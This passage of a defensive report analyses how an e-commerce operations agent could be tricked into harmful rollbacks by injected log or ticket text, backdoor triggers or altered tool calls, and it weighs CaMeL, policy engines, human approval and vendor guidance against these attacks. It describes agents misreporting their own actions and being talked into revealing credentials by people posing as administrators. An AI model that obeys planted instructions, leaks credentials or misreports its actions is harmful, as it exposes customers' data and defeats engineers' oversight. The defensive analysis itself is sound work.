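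The researchers switched off the Gemini models' outside defences, and most of the actions they tried to induce were harmless in themselves. A model might have refused something obviously dangerous, but the result is still relevant to operations agents because a rollback also looks harmless. The strongest attacker was Argon itself. Weaker Gemini models almost never succeeded against Argon within 150 attempts, which suggests that a model's resistance could decline as attackers get access to better models.

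*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was ordinary code that checked each response for secrets before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Detecting a harmful repair is harder than matching a known password, because the code needs rules about repairs.

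### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, assumes that untrusted text may deceive a model and limits what that model can do. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the design uses two models and an interpreter. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.

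Suppose an engineer asks the shop's agent to summarise ticket 311 for a colleague, Priya. The planning model might write this:

```
ticket  = read_ticket(311)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the fault", ticket)
send_message("Priya", summary)
```

The ticket contains an attacker's instruction to roll back the checkout service to release 39. The interpreter fetches the ticket, but the planning model never receives it. The quarantined model receives it and may be deceived, but it can only return text, which the interpreter stores as the summary. The program contains no rollback command, so no rollback can happen. The worst result is that Priya receives a false summary.

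The record of where values came from covers a different risk, which is that the engineer may ask the agent to send the details to the address in the ticket, which the attacker controls. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar example, in which an address extracted from an email stays marked as untrusted. The shop could mark the ticket's address the same way and have the interpreter refuse to send internal data to any address with that mark.

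*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without it, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than simple filters.

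CaMeL can reduce task completion more on other work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on professional tasks that one agent divides among four others. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

They also found that an attack could pass from one agent to another even when all of them used CaMeL. One agent read a database containing an attacker's instruction, and a coordinating agent included the result in its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed job applicants' data to an outsider. The same could happen when a diagnosing agent passes its repair plan to a coding agent. When Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and data through separate channels, none of their test attacks succeeded.

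An SC Media article says no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL when it was written, so few companies could simply enable it.

### Why fault diagnosis doesn't fit a fixed plan

CaMeL works best when the planning model can write the whole program in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan midway. They built 60 tasks that all require this, and CaMeL completed far fewer of them than an unprotected agent did.

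Diagnosis is this kind of task. In the shop's payment fault, each result determined what the agent looked at next.

The planning model could write a program with several branches. If the quarantined model attributes the problem to the latest release, the program rolls the release back, and if it attributes the problem to a lack of capacity, the program adds servers. But the attacker's note can then determine which branch runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and CaMeL doesn't prevent it.

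CaMeL could still limit the damage. If the program takes the release number from the deployment history, the attacker can cause an unnecessary rollback to release 41 but can't choose release 39. If it takes the number from the quarantined model's diagnosis, the attacker can choose the release. The shop could forbid any repair based on untrusted evidence, but then the agent couldn't act on most error logs.

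*Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes that programs record changes in fixed fields, such as the old and new release numbers, and store free text separately. An agent could often find a faulty release from the fields alone. If it had to open the free text, warning labels would be its only protection. Systems that depend on such labels are only as reliable as whoever assigns them. Narisetty and colleagues note that one such system, FIDES, treats unlabeled data as trusted.

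### Checking the action

A policy engine is ordinary code outside the model that allows, blocks or escalates each action the agent proposes. It doesn't have to decide whether the agent's diagnosis is true. Shah suggests a simple version based on LogJack, in which the agent may read freely, needs approval for changes, and can't alter permissions or run general commands. Shah expects this to stop most of LogJack's attacks but didn't test it.

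Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a design in which a policy engine can refuse an agent's actions. Across 313 test cases, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent's commands ran directly and 7.7% of the time with the engine in place. The engine also refused 11.1% of legitimate actions.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defence in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single attack template against a small model. Researchers haven't yet attacked policy engines as hard as Nasr and colleagues attacked filters.

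### A rollback policy for the shop

The shop could give its deployment system these rules, with numbers chosen for illustration:

1. The shop's build system must have signed the release, and it must be one of the three before the current one.
2. The shop's vulnerability database must list no critical flaw in it.
3. The release receives 5% of customers' requests for ten minutes before it receives the rest.
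4. The agent may roll back each service only once a day.
5. If errors or response times get worse during the ten minutes, the deployment system restores the release that was running before.
6. A request that fails rule 1, 2 or 4 needs an engineer's approval.

Suppose the attacker's note has convinced the agent that it must roll the checkout service back from release 42 to release 39. Release 39 passes rule 1 because it is the third release before 42 and has a valid signature, since the shop did build it. But the database lists the flaw that exposes card numbers, so however persuasive the note is, the request fails rule 2 and goes to an engineer.

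Without rule 2, the remaining rules would have offered little protection. If each request has a 5% chance of reaching release 39, an attacker who sends 60 requests has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of reaching it at least once. The attacker could read card numbers without causing errors or delays, so rule 5 wouldn't reverse the rollback. Gradual release and automatic reversal protect well against a release that breaks, but not against an insecure release that otherwise works.

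An attacker can also exploit the rules. They could cause errors during the ten-minute trial to get a good rollback reversed. They could also induce a harmless rollback to use up the day's allowance, so a real fault later that day would have to wait for an engineer.

### A harmful rollback that would still pass

Suppose release 41 has a flaw that lets outsiders read customers' home addresses, and only the attacker knows about it. The shop's programmers unknowingly removed the flaw when they rewrote the affected page for release 42, so the attacker has lost access to the addresses and wants it back.

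Suppose attackers cause payment errors and plant a note blaming release 42. The agent asks to return to release 41. The request passes every rule because release 41 has a valid signature, directly precedes the current release, has no known flaw and works well during the trial, and the agent has made no other rollback that day. Google's progressive authorization, which lets agents act alone on kinds of incident they have handled well before, might not help, because a rollback is a familiar repair.

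The shop could require approval for any rollback that undoes changes to code handling personal data. That would catch this case but also send many ordinary rollbacks to an engineer. The agent could instead switch off the faulty feature, as Google prefers, without bringing back old code. But not every feature has a switch, and a shop can't turn off payments for long.

### What an approving engineer needs

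*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that when an action breaks a policy, agent defences often leave the decision to a person. None of the experiments discussed here measured how often engineers would catch a harmful repair, so the value of this step is uncertain.

It also depends on how many requests engineers receive. Microsoft's figures imply 128 incidents a day. If each involved one legitimate repair, engineers would receive about 14 unnecessary requests a day at Jing's rate of wrong refusals. That could encourage the automatic approval that NIST warns about.

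Suppose the shop's agent blames a fault introduced in release 40 and asks to return to release 39. To check this, the engineer on duty needs information from outside the agent:

- the exact command and the rule it failed
- the security fixes that the rollback would remove
- the original log lines behind the diagnosis, and who could have written them
- the time of the first error and the deployment history

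The engineer would then see that release 39 exposes card numbers, that the only evidence against release 40 came from a visitor's failed search, and that release 40 had run for weeks without this fault. Rejecting the request might take a minute.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* explains that this information shouldn't come from the model, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The software around the model has to record the information at the time and store it where the agent can't change it. Current records are often incomplete. When researchers replayed existing agent logs, they rarely found approvals and never found timestamps.

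The approval must also apply to one specific command. In Jing's design, it works once and only for the exact bytes that will run. If the engineer approves a rollback to release 41 and something later changes the number to 39, the approval is no longer valid.

Better information helps less with the hidden flaw in release 41. The engineer would see that the note came from a visitor, which is a good reason to investigate further, but the list of security fixes would be empty. With payments failing, many engineers would probably approve the rollback.

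### Recommendations from NVIDIA, SANS and AWS

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, draws on six months of test attacks by the company's AI Red Team. The agents the team could exploit usually had some of the same four weaknesses: they answered people who shouldn't have had access, had tools that could run any code, could connect freely to the internet, or could read passwords and keys stored as plain text.

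Telling agents to behave safely gave little protection. The team often got an agent to comply by posing as administrators or claiming to be debugging it. A second model that reviewed commands also tended to accept routine ones, such as installing a package or running tests, even though an attacker can use them to run any code.

Restricting network connections made the team's attacks slower and less reliable but didn't stop them completely, because the team could often persuade agents to reveal their credentials in the chat. NVIDIA therefore recommends keeping long-lived credentials out of the agent's reach. Elsewhere, NVIDIA warns that a check on tool calls can't track what happens after a permitted tool starts another program, so the operating system has to limit that program too.

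In guidance described by Help Net Security, SANS and AWS specialists similarly conclude that "the model is never the control." Their most important recommendation is to block every tool call that a rule doesn't explicitly allow. High-impact actions should go to a person however confident the model is, which makes sense because a deceived model may be very confident.

The specialists also recommend circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent when it crosses a set limit. Suspension includes revoking the agent's credentials, blocking its network connections and disabling its tools. A circuit breaker would quickly stop a series of harmful repairs, but an attacker might trip it to leave the shop without its agent during an outage.

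Neither publication is a controlled comparison. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it tested or how often attacks succeeded with and without each control, and it mostly tested agents that people use through chat. The SANS and AWS guidance is expert advice, and AWS sells security services. Still, the advice fits the results of experiments by Nasr and colleagues and by Jing.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two is a simpler test. According to SC Media's summary, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems and change things outside itself. Unlike the SANS and AWS rule about data theft, this rule covers a harmful rollback. The shop's current agent breaks it because the agent does all three.

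The shop could comply by hiding customers' text from the agent, as AIOpsShield does, or by making the agent read-only. Either would prevent some repairs. The shop could also have one agent read the logs and another make the changes, but this would help only if the second agent didn't treat the first one's diagnosis as trusted.

### What each control does against each kind of attack

Most of these controls were designed for poisoned inputs, so the entries for poisoned training data and altered tool calls are mostly inferred from how the controls work.

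| Control | Poisoned training data | Poisoned inputs | Altered tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filters | Little help, because a trigger can look ordinary | Stop simple attacks | No help |
| CaMeL | Helps if only the quarantined model reads the trigger | Blocks unplanned actions, but not a bad choice between planned ones | Little help if a relay rewrites the plan |
| Policy engine | Blocks actions that break a rule | Blocks actions that break a rule | Blocks actions that break a rule, if it checks the final command |
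| Human approval | Helps if the engineer has independent evidence | Helps if the engineer has independent evidence | Helps if the engineer sees the final command |
| Network limits | Stop a backdoor that downloads code | Stop some theft of data | Stop some theft of data and downloads |
| Signed model responses | No help | No help after the agent has read the false text | Reveal the change |

CaMeL's protection against a backdoor depends on where the trigger appears. If an attacker puts the trigger "stale basket ledger" in a failed search, the planning model never reads it, and the quarantined model has no tools to misuse, though it could still return a false diagnosis. But if an engineer's own request contains an ordinary trigger, such as a common file path, the planning model could write the harmful command into the program. Narisetty and colleagues exclude attackers who control the model's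 weights from their threat model, so CaMeL's benchmark results don't measure this risk.

The backdoor that Hu and colleagues trained downloads a script from the attacker's address, so network limits would have stopped it unless the shop had allowed connections to that address. Network limits wouldn't stop a rollback to release 39, because the shop already has that release on its own servers.

The shop should put the policy engine inside the deployment system, where it checks the command that will run. If the engine checks the command before it passes through a relay, the relay can change release 41 to release 39 after the check. The agent's account must not be able to edit the rules or the vulnerability database. Otherwise, an attacker could get the agent to remove release 39 from the list of vulnerable releases and then ask for the rollback again.
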